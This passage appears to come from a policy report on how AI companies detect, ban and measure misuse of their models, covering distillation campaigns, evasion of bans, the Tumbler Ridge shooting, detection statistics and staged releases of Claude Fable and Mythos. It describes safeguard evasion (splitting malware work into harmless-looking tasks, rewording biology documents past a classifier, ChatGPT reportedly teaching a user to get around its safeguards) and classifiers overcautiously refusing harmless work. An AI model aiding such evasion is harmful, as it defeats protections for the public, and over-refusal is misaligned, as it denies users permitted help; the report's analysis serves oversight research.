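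Zhipu's campaign provides unusually direct evidence that safeguards on one model can push misuse to others. The company first tried to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but Fable's safeguards made the answers less useful and Zhipu eventually gave up. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to one of Anthropic's own older models, Claude Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

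Bans also work poorly against companies that collect Claude's answers indirectly, because these companies don't need to hold the accounts that an AI provider would ban. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect conversations for training.

Successful distillation could make other kinds of displacement worse. Claude's safeguards don't transfer to a model that someone trains on its answers. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the training conversations contained little about those subjects. If a company releases such a model with open weights, people banned from Claude can use some of Claude's abilities where Anthropic can't see what they do.

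### Defences against return

**Identity checks** make it harder to open a new account. Anthropic can require users to prove who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. Like phone checks on Facebook, this should mainly deter people who need many accounts. But the criminal group that attacked the 30 AI companies had already automated passing identity checks at financial exchanges and online marketplaces. Someone using a stolen key avoids the check altogether, because the key belongs to a real customer.

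**Account linking** is a way to deal with spare accounts. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against them together. In one Russian drone project, it linked nine accounts. The group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so Anthropic would have found nothing wrong from those conversations alone. Linking can close an account before its owner switches to it, but a mistaken link can also get an innocent person banned, and there may be nothing in that person's conversations to explain why.

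When one company finds an operation, it can help others recognise it by sharing **indicators**, such as web addresses or patterns of behaviour. OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to its service after a ban, and the tip led Anthropic to an account that was writing political posts about Kenya in batches of 50. OpenAI and Meta have also exchanged information about scam centres. These examples show that sharing can work, but neither OpenAI's October 2025 report nor Anthropic's says how many bans came from another company's tip, or how long the tip took to arrive. Sharing also can't stop anyone from using an open-weight model.

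Changes to the product give AI companies an advantage that social platforms mostly lack. Facebook can remove a spammer's account, but the spammer's next account can post the same message until Facebook detects it. If an AI company trains its model to refuse a request, or adds a classifier to block it, the safeguard applies to every user at once. It works on a banned person with a new name or a thief with a stolen API key without the company having to identify them.

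There is some evidence that this works. Besides Zhipu's retreat from Fable, Anthropic describes a researcher who spent several weeks planning experiments on dangerous bird flu. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used only its weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. Like Zhipu, the researcher moved to a less protected model, but in this case the older model could do less.

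Safeguards also failed in the same cases. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. In another case, Claude refused to prepare a report for Chinese security officials, then complied after further prompting. Anthropic says it is using these findings to develop new safeguards and train its models. Its report doesn't include repeated tests to show how long a new safeguard works before users get around it.

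A product change also affects honest users. Two scientists described in Anthropic's report were redesigning toxins, work that can lead to painkillers as well as poisons, and the company's classifier largely let them continue. A stricter classifier would have blocked much legitimate medical work. Anthropic concludes that companies should offer the most capable biological tools only to people they have vetted, so a user's identity matters again in the areas where it is hardest to decide what to refuse.

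### The missing return rate

The published cases show several patterns that researchers also found on social platforms: offenders return under new names, recover quickly when they have spare resources, and can move elsewhere when one place improves its protection. But offenders who need an audience keep it when an AI company bans them. Stop News, for example, can keep its viewers on TikTok and YouTube when it changes the model that writes its scripts.

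These reports don't provide a return rate. OpenAI and Anthropic could follow a fixed group of banned operations and publish how many they found again within, say, 90 days. That number would still be a minimum. If 40 out of 100 operations came back and the company recognised ten, it would report a return rate of 10%. If it then got better at linking accounts and recognised 20, the reported rate would double even though the actual rate was still 40%.

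It is even harder to tell how much misuse a ban prevents across all providers. The banning service's data leave out misuse that moves elsewhere, as Reddit's data left out what communities did after leaving. Misuse that moves to open-weight models may not appear in any company's data.

For some kinds of misuse, researchers could estimate the wider effect of bans by measuring the harm itself. The decoy servers that recorded DDoS attacks did so whichever service the attacker had paid, and similar decoys could record attacks by AI agents before and after a large round of bans. Fraudulent letters and surveillance plans would be much harder to measure because they may leave no trace that an outsider can connect to AI.

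## User reports, harm outside the service and rare catastrophic misuse

Platforms learn about some of the abuse they miss from complaints. The journalist in the Instagram case knew about the threats against her and pressed Meta until it found them. AI companies seldom get complaints like hers, because the person misusing a chatbot is usually the only one who sees the conversation. Any harm tends to happen outside the service, and the request may look the same as an honest one. This makes it harder to learn from misuse, especially the rare kinds that could do the most damage.

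### The missing reporter

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) describes how trust and safety teams long worked reactively, for instance by removing content that users had flagged. Companies now look for more of the abuse themselves, but they still rely on user reports as well as classifiers to deal with hate and harassment.

Private messages are the closest thing on a social platform to a chatbot conversation, since they have no wider audience. WhatsApp and Messenger encrypt personal messages so that even Meta can't read them, but the recipient can still report them. When someone reports a WhatsApp user, Meta receives up to the last five messages that user sent them. In a chatbot conversation the recipient is software, so no one will report misuse and the company needs to have built a system to flag it. Unlike WhatsApp, AI companies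 can usually scan the conversations, but not when people reach the model through a service that keeps no records.

Sometimes victims talk to an AI model without knowing it. In two weeks, the dating apps that Anthropic investigated put at least 25,000 people in touch with characters played by Claude. These people had no reason to complain to Anthropic, because the apps told them the characters were human. The operator's software tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot. A reviewer reading a single exchange would probably have missed the scheme too, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app.

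The lack of reports also makes the proactive rate useless, because a company that receives no reports of misuse has a rate of 100% however much it misses. A survey like Instagram's wouldn't help much either, because a random sample of chatbot users would include offenders but few of their victims. A survey of the general public could reach the victims, but someone who receives a fraudulent letter seldom knows whether a chatbot wrote it.

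### Harm outside the service

Facebook can count how many people saw a hateful post before it was removed, but an AI company often doesn't know what a user did with its model's output. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes four cases. In three of them, the security-camera project, a scam aimed at job seekers and a novice's malware, the company had not confirmed any real-world success. The fourth was a business that ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for political clients. Anthropic could report that those accounts had engaged with tens of thousands of real ones because this harm took place in public, where it could be observed.

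Offenders occasionally reveal the outcome themselves. The weapons engineers in Yemen test-fired a guided rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. A company that learns about outcomes this way will hear mostly about failures, because people who succeed have less reason to ask for help.

Some developers are a further step away from the harm because people use their models through other companies' products. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops for the US standards agency NIST. They found that developers, hosts and other providers each have only part of the information they need. Combining it is difficult because activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Promises of privacy to business customers can also prevent sharing.

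Without data on outcomes, a company can find out whether a new safeguard reduced flagged conversations, but not whether fewer networks were hacked or fewer pensioners defrauded. It also can't tell which kind of misuse does the most damage, so it doesn't know which safeguard to build first.

### Requests that serve attack and defence

Security researchers need many of the same tools as attackers, so Meta allows educational and defensive uses of its AI models, but it may act against users who are especially persistent in seeking forbidden output. The content of a request may reveal little about the user's intent. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a criminal who claimed to have earned rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies, and who had also broken into both companies and extorted them.

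Platforms face a version of this problem, since a post that condemns a slur may repeat it, but a reviewer can usually judge the intent by reading the whole post. With an AI system, the evidence of intent may be in a different conversation or may not exist. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to request prices, draft tender documents and look up suppliers, and Anthropic found each request mundane on its own. But the manager also used Claude to help write briefings for a director, which openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

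This ambiguity also limits what a company can learn by labelling a random sample of conversations. Suppose 20 conversations out of 10,000 clearly break the rules and another 80 could be either research or crime. Prevalence is then between 0.2% and 1%, and a larger sample won't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the labels.

### Other sources of evidence

Tips from security firms, police and other AI companies can reveal misuse that a developer has missed, but they depend on somebody outside the company noticing the harm and connecting it to a particular model. Incident databases gather reports more widely. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two of the largest. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses language models to collect incidents from the international news and has more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database,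 which relies on submissions, has more than 1,600.

That tenfold difference is weak evidence of how much harm AI does. Rao and colleagues report that each database has its own criteria, that people disagree about what an "AI incident" is, and that no central body receives reports. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. A total may therefore rise because journalists have become more interested in AI. An ordinary fraud that no newspaper covers is unlikely to be in the databases.

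Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, looked for harm from AI that never makes the news. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a language model to pick out 575,000 about such harm. This approach can capture reports from people who never used an AI tool but were harmed by someone who did. Some wrote that they had become targets of fake sexual images after a popular AI tool added a feature for undressing people in photos.

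But most of the posts aren't about misuse. The largest category, at 45%, was user frustration, which includes subscription problems and minor annoyances. Posts about weapons development were too rare to have their own category. The model had the most trouble identifying who was using the AI, which matters a great deal for misuse. It was right only 67% of the time, partly because many posts don't make this clear.

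The study reports that its filter had a precision of 70% and a recall of 97%, but the recall figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected posts. The percentages imply that 35 of the 50 accepted posts and one of the 50 rejected posts described AI harm. In the full collection, rejected posts outnumber accepted ones by about nine to one. If one in 50 of all rejected posts described AI harm, the filter missed about 100,000 such posts and found about 400,000, so its recall was closer to 80%. That estimate depends on a single missed post, so recall is uncertain even for a subject that people discuss openly in hundreds of thousands of posts.

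Companies can also study users' conversations with their AI without having staff read most of them. Anthropic used Clio, a tool that summarises patterns across large numbers of conversations, to help find the cases in its 2025 report. Rao and colleagues cite Clio's developers, who describe a trade-off between privacy and detail. Summaries protect people best when they cover large groups, but the most dangerous misuse may involve only a handful of users. A company can use Clio to discover a new kind of scam, but it needs more intrusive monitoring to find one person planning an attack.

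### Legal duties to report incidents

Lawmakers have begun to require developers to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, companies with the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, such as deaths or serious damage to property, to the European Commission's AI Office. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed the same year, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

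These laws should make it harder for a company to keep a known incident quiet, but a company can't report harm it has never heard about. California partly addresses this by letting members of the public file reports too. However, harm from misuse generally counts only if it is catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the misuse that AI companies describe in their threat reports falls far below that level, and so does the best-known case of violence by a user whom an AI company had already banned.

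### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people and then herself. According to DW, she first shot her mother and stepbrother at home. paNOW's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that she then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. About 25 people were injured. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) revealed that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

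O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account before the attack and passed it to human reviewers. They closed it and considered telling the police, but did not see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI then required for a referral. The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users had missed. The company found it only after her name became public.

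O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the first account to the police. Its new criteria allow that someone may be about to commit violence even if they never mention a target, method or time. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* sets out the same policy and says that mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of people who return after a ban.

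In a letter written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had started refining its criteria with experts "several months ago". OpenAI may therefore have had looser criteria before the attack without applying them to accounts it had already closed. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March the AI minister asked the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. Reviewing old cases would be a sensible routine after any change in the rules, since a lesson from one case may apply to people the company has already reviewed.

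Nobody can say whether a call to the police would have prevented the shooting, and the right account is easy to pick out once the attack has happened. Suppose a company bans 5,000 people a year over violent conversations, and five of them will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the company might send police 50 names, including one of the five, while with a looser one it might send 1,000, including four. Recall would rise from 20% to 80%, but police would also receive the names of 996 people who would never attack anyone. OpenAI has cited the distress of an unexpected police visit as one reason for caution.

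*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) argues for openness about how companies decide whether to call the police, instead of a broader duty to call them. OpenAI could start by publishing how many people it refers to police and how often police find a real threat. It already reports receiving 28 emergency requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2026, but that figure doesn't include the warnings OpenAI sends to police. Even good referral figures wouldn't show how many attacks were prevented, because when police visit someone and no attack follows, nobody knows whether the visit was the reason.

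Outsiders have learned about the case slowly. In September 2026 an American journalist published some of the shooter's conversations. In them, ChatGPT taught her how to get around its safeguards, according to Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*. British Columbia's privacy commissioner had been asking OpenAI for information since February, and in September ordered the company to produce it. By the end of October OpenAI was challenging the order in court, and several victims and their families were suing the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for not alerting the police.

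### What finding nothing can prove

OpenAI had found the Tumbler Ridge case. For the worst kinds of misuse, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands, a company may have found no cases. How reassuring that is depends on how many conversations the company monitored and what share of such misuse its monitoring would catch.

Suppose a company monitors *n* conversations, a share *p* of them involve catastrophic misuse, and its monitoring catches a share *r* of those. The chance that any one conversation leads to a detection is *p* × *r*. If the cases are independent, the chance of finding nothing is:

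(1 − p × r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n × p × r)

To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, set this chance to 5%. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, *n* × *p* × *r* must equal 3, which gives:

p = 3 ÷ (n × r)

If a company finds no cases in a billion conversations and its recall is perfect, the statistical rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of three cases per billion. If its recall is 10%, finding none is equivalent to checking only 100 million conversations with perfect recall, so the bound is 3 ÷ 100 million, or 30 cases per billion. With a recall of 1%, it is 300 per billion.

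Monitoring more conversations lowers the possible rate of misuse but not the possible number of cases. Multiplying both sides by *n* gives 3 ÷ *r*, which is 30 cases at 10% recall whether the company has monitored a million conversations or a trillion. If a single case could be a disaster, the number matters more than the rate, and only better recall can lower that number.

Prevalence is a poor guide to such cases because it counts every violation equally. Suppose a million of those billion conversations break the rules, mostly for spam, and ten of them involve catastrophic misuse. Prevalence is 0.1%. If the company halves the spam, prevalence falls to about 0.05%, which looks like a big improvement even though all ten dangerous cases remain. If the dangerous cases instead double to 20 and the spam stays the same, prevalence rises only from 0.1% to 0.100001%.

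Recall is also hardest to measure for this kind of misuse, because a company may have no known cases to test its monitoring against. It can use testers who imitate offenders, but if monitoring catches all 30 attempts in a test, by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 10% of such attempts. This limit applies to real offenders only if they behave like the testers.

The most capable offenders are probably the hardest to detect. Anthropic points out that open malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, while skilled ones make their requests look beneficial. If a company catches 90 of 95 clumsy offenders and none of five skilled ones, its recall is 90%, but it has missed all the offenders it most needed to find. Intentions can be hidden even from the people doing the work. Thousands of scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive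 research.

### Biological research with Claude

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company believes no other firm had published such evidence. It doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its account.

The first case shows how a classifier can help investigators as well as block requests. The classifier stopped Claude from helping with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The application also indicated that the work would be done at a military institute, and the combination worried Anthropic enough to investigate. The investigation led to the platform that was giving dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. After the ban, Claude helped edit further documents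 from the same research. These emphasised what the altered virus had lost instead of what it had gained, and the different wording may have been enough to get past the classifier.

The classifier did not block the main work in the last three cases. In one, Claude took about an hour to draft an entire grant application for research on how certain viruses evade the immune system. The project focused on weakening a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The other two cases were the toxin projects. Anthropic says the classifier worked as designed in both, because it is meant to keep novices from making known weapons of catastrophic potential. Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported countries, not for the biology in their work.

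Anthropic has also searched by institution, examining 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. This kind of search can find misuse that classifiers miss, but only if Anthropic can link an account to an institution it already distrusts.

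None of this gives an estimate of recall, the share of misuse that is detected. Anthropic concludes that its classifiers robustly protect the subjects they cover, but a request that got past both the classifiers and the investigators would not appear in the report. The known cases also all involve working scientists whose grant applications and progress reports gave clues about their employers. Someone working alone, from a country where Claude is available, would leave far fewer clues.

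## The record of iterative deployment as a safety strategy

AI companies can cite several cases in which people's use of a model taught them something that testing had missed. They have published much less about whether their subsequent changes reduced misuse. The record begins in 2019 with a model whose use OpenAI could not monitor directly.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several coherent paragraphs. The company had built four versions and at first released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. It released two larger ones in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate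 abuse on social media.

The delay gave OpenAI time to study each version before releasing a bigger one, and gave others time to prepare. Four universities and institutes studied GPT-2 under special agreements. Cornell University, for example, examined how susceptible people were to disinformation written by language models. In May OpenAI also published sample text from all four versions, so that others could train people and classifiers to recognise it.

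Anyone could download a released version of GPT-2 and run it privately, so OpenAI had no conversations to search for misuse. Its staff instead watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who didn't understand the technology well, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. Nobody in these forums seemed to have started writing code. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled offenders was not as immediate as OpenAI had thought.

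That finding helped OpenAI decide to release the larger versions, but it covered only people who discuss their plans in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe. They also expected someone to eventually build an easy interface for producing text at scale, which could open misuse to people without technical skills. OpenAI launched such an interface seven months later, when it began giving outside developers access to its API.

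Staging a release also works only while nobody else can build the same model. A student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove it could be done. By November, Solaiman and colleagues no longer believed that withholding the largest version would stop a determined group. Nobody measured whether the nine-month staged release had prevented any harm, and it is hard to see how anyone could have without a comparable model that was released all at once.

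### Miles Brundage's objection

In a 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI attributed its caution over GPT-2 to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden jump, and contrasted this with iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He said the release had foreshadowed iterative deployment and was "100% consistent" with it (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one, and Brundage said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump.

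Brundage co-wrote the 2019 report and OpenAI's 2022 article on what it had learned from deployment, and he praised most of the 2025 statement. He objected to the burden of proof he saw in its account of GPT-2, not to learning from release itself. He took OpenAI to be saying that concerns are alarmist without overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that developers should otherwise "just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

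The 2019 report supports Brundage on the history, since it describes using findings from the smaller versions to guide decisions about the larger ones. OpenAI seems to have softened its wording. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, an essay on the blog thezvi, quotes a version of the statement that uses GPT-2 as an example of caution "disproportionate" to a system's apparent power. OpenAI's current text uses "outsized" instead and adds that the company only "initially" held the model back, but it still contrasts that caution with iterative deployment.

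This dispute also matters for later releases, because a lack of visible misuse is easy to misread. In GPT-2's case, it could mean that OpenAI's caution was unnecessary, that the caution worked, or that misuse happened where OpenAI wasn't looking. A company that always concludes its caution was unnecessary will become a little less careful after every release that seems to go well.

### Lessons from models that companies could monitor

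OpenAI controlled access to GPT-3 and could see how people used it. In a 2022 account, it described spam and racist role-play that it hadn't expected, and admitted some mistakes of its own. It had thought of GPT-3 as an internal research project, so it had filtered toxic material from the training data less aggressively than it might have. It had also been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them. It filtered later models' training data more thoroughly and revised its policies.

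OpenAI wrote that its approach had reduced various harms compared with a more hands-off one, but it gave no figures. The pilot study of output limits comes closest to measuring an effect. It was useful because it showed that a safeguard wasn't working, which enforcement counts rarely show.

Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts also led the company to change its safeguards. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. A user's technical skill was a poor predictor of the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic therefore expanded its classifiers to look for techniques associated with high scores, and that it is developing ways to recognise an AI agent that runs many steps of an attack by itself. Anthropic now also blocks some requests to its most capable models as they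 arrive, such as those for ransomware.

Guru and colleagues don't say how well any of this works. Anthropic could find out by running the old and new classifiers on the same accounts' records, and could publish how much earlier the new ones would have caught each user. OpenAI tried something similar in July 2026, after limited internal use exposed failures in a model's own behaviour that its evaluations had missed. It reported that new safeguards caught considerably more of the failures in a small replay test, but gave no numbers.

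### Published measurements of new safeguards

Most of the available numbers concern Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Fable has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. Fable's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model, and divert any they detect to a less capable model. Before launch, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

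Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases.

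Figures for how well a particular fix works are rare in this field, but this one covers a single known technique, and Anthropic doesn't say how often the classifier stops variations on it. The fix may also have prevented little harm, since every weaker model that Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic may not have needed a public release to learn about the problem, since researchers at a partner company found it and could presumably have done the same work before the launch.

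The other published figures are about false alarms. Anthropic had deliberately made Fable's classifiers too strict, and users noticed at once. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complaining that Fable rejected even harmless tasks such as reading a blog post. The classifier that blocks the Amazon technique made this problem worse for programmers. Anthropic has since loosened other parts of the system. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the changes to Fable 5, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes those in the next version of the model.

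| Change | Published result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| New classifier after the Amazon report | Blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | One known way around the safeguards |
| Narrower biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer diversions of biology requests | All diversions, most of them probably harmless |
| Cybersecurity changes in Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives | Harmless requests blocked |

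None of these figures shows whether misuse fell. Suppose the old biology classifier diverted 1,000 requests a day, ten of them dangerous, and the new one diverts 150. Those 150 could include all ten dangerous requests or none, and diversions would fall by 85% either way. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it published no rate.

Companies know more about false alarms than about missed misuse because honest users complain when a model refuses to help them, but nobody complains when a safeguard lets an offender through. Release therefore gives a company plenty of evidence that its safeguards are too strict and very little that they are too weak, so a company that responds to this evidence will tend to loosen them.

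Anthropic has tried to make up for some of the missing complaints. It invites security researchers to report ways around Fable's safeguards through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. With its partners, Anthropic has also drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for rating how severe a jailbreak is. The score depends on how much more the technique lets an attacker do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

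A shared scale should help companies decide which problems to fix first, but it would be a poor measure of progress. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a software flaw called Log4Shell. In December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, this would have been a severe failure. Today it would score zero, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A company's record could therefore improve just because other tools had become as capable as its model.

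### Arguments for learning from release

Developers can be wrong about what people will do with their models, as OpenAI was with GPT-3. Testers can look only for the misuse they think of, and they lack a criminal's motives, contacts and stolen data. Anthropic could have imagined a largely automated espionage campaign like GTG-1002's beforehand, but could not have known which of many imaginable attacks would become common.

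A developer can learn what an unreleased model is able to do, but not what people will want from it. Withholding the model also may not protect the public for long. After the group at Brown published its version of GPT-2, people could use a similar model whatever OpenAI decided.

Gradual release may also help society adapt. Solaiman and colleagues hoped that people would become a little more skeptical of what they read during the nine months of GPT-2's staged release. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and the benefit depends on what people do with the time. For example, a bank that learns AI can find flaws in its software is safer months later only if it has fixed them.

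### Arguments against learning from release

OpenAI learns from misuse that harms people, and nobody asks for their consent. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public". He also warned that gradual rollouts may expose people to harmful capabilities before the company has dealt with them.

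How much harm misuse does before a company stops it depends on how different each model is from the last. Suppose a new kind of AI-assisted fraud harms ten people a day, and a company needs 60 days to discover and stop it, by which time 600 people have been harmed. If the next model makes a new version of the fraud 20% more effective, and the company's experience with the first version doesn't help it respond any faster, 720 people are harmed. If the model makes the fraud ten times as effective, 6,000 people are harmed in the same 60 days.

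Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models very often with minor changes between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's models would differ so little, and OpenAI's own writing gives his doubts some support. Its 2025 statement called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* referred to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", which is hard to reconcile with each model closely resembling the one before.

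The value of a lesson from release also depends on how much it adds to what the company could have learned more safely. If a month of testing with fraud investigators would have revealed the scheme in the example, the first 600 people were harmed needlessly. Companies that describe what they learned from deployment rarely discuss whether they could have learned it through better testing.

Finally, a company can correct a mistake only if it still controls the model. Anthropic withdrew Fable from every user in June, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded. Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as an online service and later as a file anyone could run. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model's weights leaked 12 days after the online service opened. The developer of an open-weight model can still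 learn from its misuse and make the next version safer, but offenders can keep using the old one.

### Staged and verified access in 2026

Companies now decide more carefully who gets access to their most capable models first. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to organisations that defend important software. Mythos was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted defenders to fix them before attackers had a similar tool. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the project started with about 50 partners, and in June Anthropic announced about 150 more. Guru and colleagues write that Glasswing also lets Anthropic study the model's offensive abilities before the public can use them.

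In June, Anthropic went further by releasing Fable to the public with strict safeguards and giving Glasswing partners Mythos with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. It also began keeping all conversations with these models for 30 days, even when customers reach them through another company's service. This closes one of the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, but a planned system for business customers of Fable 5.1 may open another. According to ITPro, the system would store the data in infrastructure controlled entirely by the customer, so Anthropic may learn less from their conversations.

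Security professionals can now apply to Anthropic for more access. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted applicants. Life scientists have a similar programme, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the latest Mythos is open to vetted organisations through these programmes. OpenAI runs one called Trusted Access for Cyber, which Liu, in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, compares to Anthropic's after enrolling in it.

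Vetting addresses a problem that classifiers can't solve, because security professionals and criminals ask for much the same help. Anthropic says in its explanation of Fable's safeguards that the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. But vetting can only establish who an organisation is when it applies, so an employee could still misuse the access, or someone could steal it.

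OpenAI has added more checks before release. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. These two measures mainly guard against models that misbehave on their own, but the reviews between stages also let OpenAI consider misuse before anyone outside the company can attempt it.

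OpenAI also wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training their most advanced models. Its long-term aim is a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls this an aspiration because AI is harder to predict than an aircraft. Reviews and safety cases would put more of the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, which is where Brundage thought it belonged. The size of that shift would depend on what evidence reviewers demand and whether they ever refuse approval.

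### Iterative deployment or a retreat from it

Staged access is still iterative deployment in the same sense as GPT-2's release, because what a company learns at one stage informs the next. OpenAI's 2025 statement also allowed for limiting dangerous models to trusted users. But the new practice retreats from the idea that wide public use is the best way to learn about misuse. A bank's security team can show Anthropic how well Mythos finds flaws and how often it is wrong, but not how an extortion gang, which isn't allowed access, would use the model.

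Companies therefore have to learn about real offenders from less capable models and hope the lessons apply to stronger ones. This is sensible for hacking and biology, where a single success could do enormous damage. But it weakens the claim that release makes the next model safer, because companies now have the least opportunity to observe misuse of the most dangerous abilities.

The order of events has also changed. With GPT-3, OpenAI discovered misuse and then added restrictions. Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable, then removed restrictions as its classifier improved. This shifts much of the burden while the company learns from victims of misuse to honest users, such as a nurse who gets answers from a weaker model for a few weeks. It improves on the approach Chaudhry criticised, provided the company has good evidence each time it removes a restriction.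 So far, the public evidence is mostly a decline in false alarms.

In a staged release, someone also has to choose who gets access first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board make this choice, so that outside auditors wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. Anthropic chooses its Glasswing partners in consultation with the US government. This involves an outside party, but a partner that depends on Mythos to protect its systems still has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

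### Fable and Mythos in Anthropic's misuse cases

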